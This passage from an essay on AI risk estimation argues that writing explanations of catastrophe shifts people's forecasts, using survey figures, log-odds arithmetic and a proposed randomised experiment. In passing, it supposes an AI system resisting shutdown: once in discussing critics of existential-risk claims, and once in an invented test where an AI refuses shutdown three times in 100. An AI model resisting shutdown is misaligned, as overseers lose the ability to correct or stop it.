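More recent forecasts allow a comparison that doesn't depend on who has explained what. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

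That is a difference of 1.7 in log-odds, nearly twice the effect of writing an explanation. The same experts answered both questions, so any explaining they had done in earlier years was the same for both. Their assumption about progress probably caused most of the difference. Some of it may still be an explanation effect, because they read a description of each world, and the one of rapid progress may have brought dangers to mind.

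People who come to expect faster progress should therefore become more worried even if they never write about catastrophe. Expectations have been moving that way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

Superforecasters do take some dangers from AI seriously. In the May and June survey, they gave a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62%, and the public's was 35%.

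### One explanation or hundreds

So far the estimate has given each person a single explanation, but some people have spent years writing about one mechanism. If every explanation added 0.96, ten of them would take a person from 5% to 99.9%. That can't be how it works, so later explanations must add less. If each added half as much as the one before, the total would approach

$$0.96\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) = 1.92.$$

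Explaining could then account for 3.8 across the two camps combined, or 72% of the gap between them in the 2023 project. If only the first explanation counts, the figure stays at 36%. In the earlier tournament, 3.8 is larger than the whole gap, so either the assumption is too strong for those participants or something else was moving the two camps' views closer together.

I know of no experiment that settles whether the effect levels off, but the limited evidence suggests it does. People who believed a conspiracy theory were no surer of it after writing a second page about it, and Kokotajlo's forecast didn't move towards the date in his team's scenario while they were writing it.

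People also choose what to explain. Many safety researchers presumably took up the subject because it already worried them, so part of the difference in worry between them and other people existed before they wrote anything. But choice can also magnify a small effect of explaining. Someone who becomes slightly more worried after explaining a catastrophe may read more about catastrophes, meet other worried people and explain the idea to friends.

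Even if we knew the size of the effect, we wouldn't know from that alone whether people in general should be more or less worried. Removing the effect of one written explanation would lower the concerned participants' median from 20% to 8.7% but raise the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.31%. An engineer who has just written a safety case and puts the chance of serious failure at 1% would raise that estimate to 2.6%. Someone who has explained both a catastrophe and a safe outcome that they find plausible may need no correction. These adjustments are also too large if explaining brought a good reason to mind.

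### The cause of a belief and its truth

Even if explaining had produced most of someone's fear of AI, AI could still be dangerous. Concluding otherwise would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. True beliefs have psychological causes too. Similarly, if a thermometer is stuck at 30 degrees Celsius, it could still be hot outside, and you need another thermometer to find out.

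If a researcher would have become equally worried whether or not the danger was real, their worry is no evidence either way. It multiplies a listener's odds by 1, so a listener who thought a catastrophe 5% likely should stay at 5%, not drop to 1%. The listener still has to judge the researcher's arguments on their merits.

*Big bang, low bar* cites a *Washington Post* article that quoted critics who said claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". That may fairly describe how some people hold the belief, but it isn't evidence about whether a future AI system will resist shutdown. Similarly, if a company's engineers talked themselves into trusting its safeguards, it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the safeguards will fail.

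### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with people who have no settled view. Researchers would give everyone the same two pages of facts about how current AI systems behave and what safeguards developers use. They would then randomly assign each person to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, explain why it won't, explain both in random order, or only summarise the facts. The researchers should tell participants that their task was assigned at random, so that nobody takes it as a hint. Everyone would then estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

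If the people who only summarise the facts average 10%, the borrowed figures predict these results:

| Task | No explanation effect | Effect of 0.46 | Effect of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a catastrophe | 10% | 14.9% | 22.5% |
| Explain safety | 10% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Explain both | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Summarise the facts | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Researchers could also run the two-group sum test on the results from people who explained one side. The experiment would need about 1,600 people, roughly 400 in each of four groups. Researchers could show each explanation to another participant who writes nothing, which would separate the effect of writing an explanation from the effect of reading it.

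To test belief perseverance, researchers need a fact they can later retract. They might invent a test in which an AI system accepted shutdown 97 times out of 100. People explaining a catastrophe could use the three refusals, and people explaining safety could use the 97 successes. After everyone estimated the chance of catastrophe, the researchers would admit that they had invented the test and ask for new estimates. Some participants in each group should never see the test, so that their answers show where the other estimates should return. If the catastrophe group stayed above that level and the safety group stayed below it, the retracted result would still be affecting both groups' estimates.

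The researchers should ask everyone again after a month and after a year, and find out what they have read about AI in the meantime. If the groups' answers converge, an explanation written years ago is unlikely to be the source of today's disagreements. If people instead keep reading about whichever outcome they happened to explain, and the groups move further apart, one afternoon of writing could account for much more of the gap than the table suggests.
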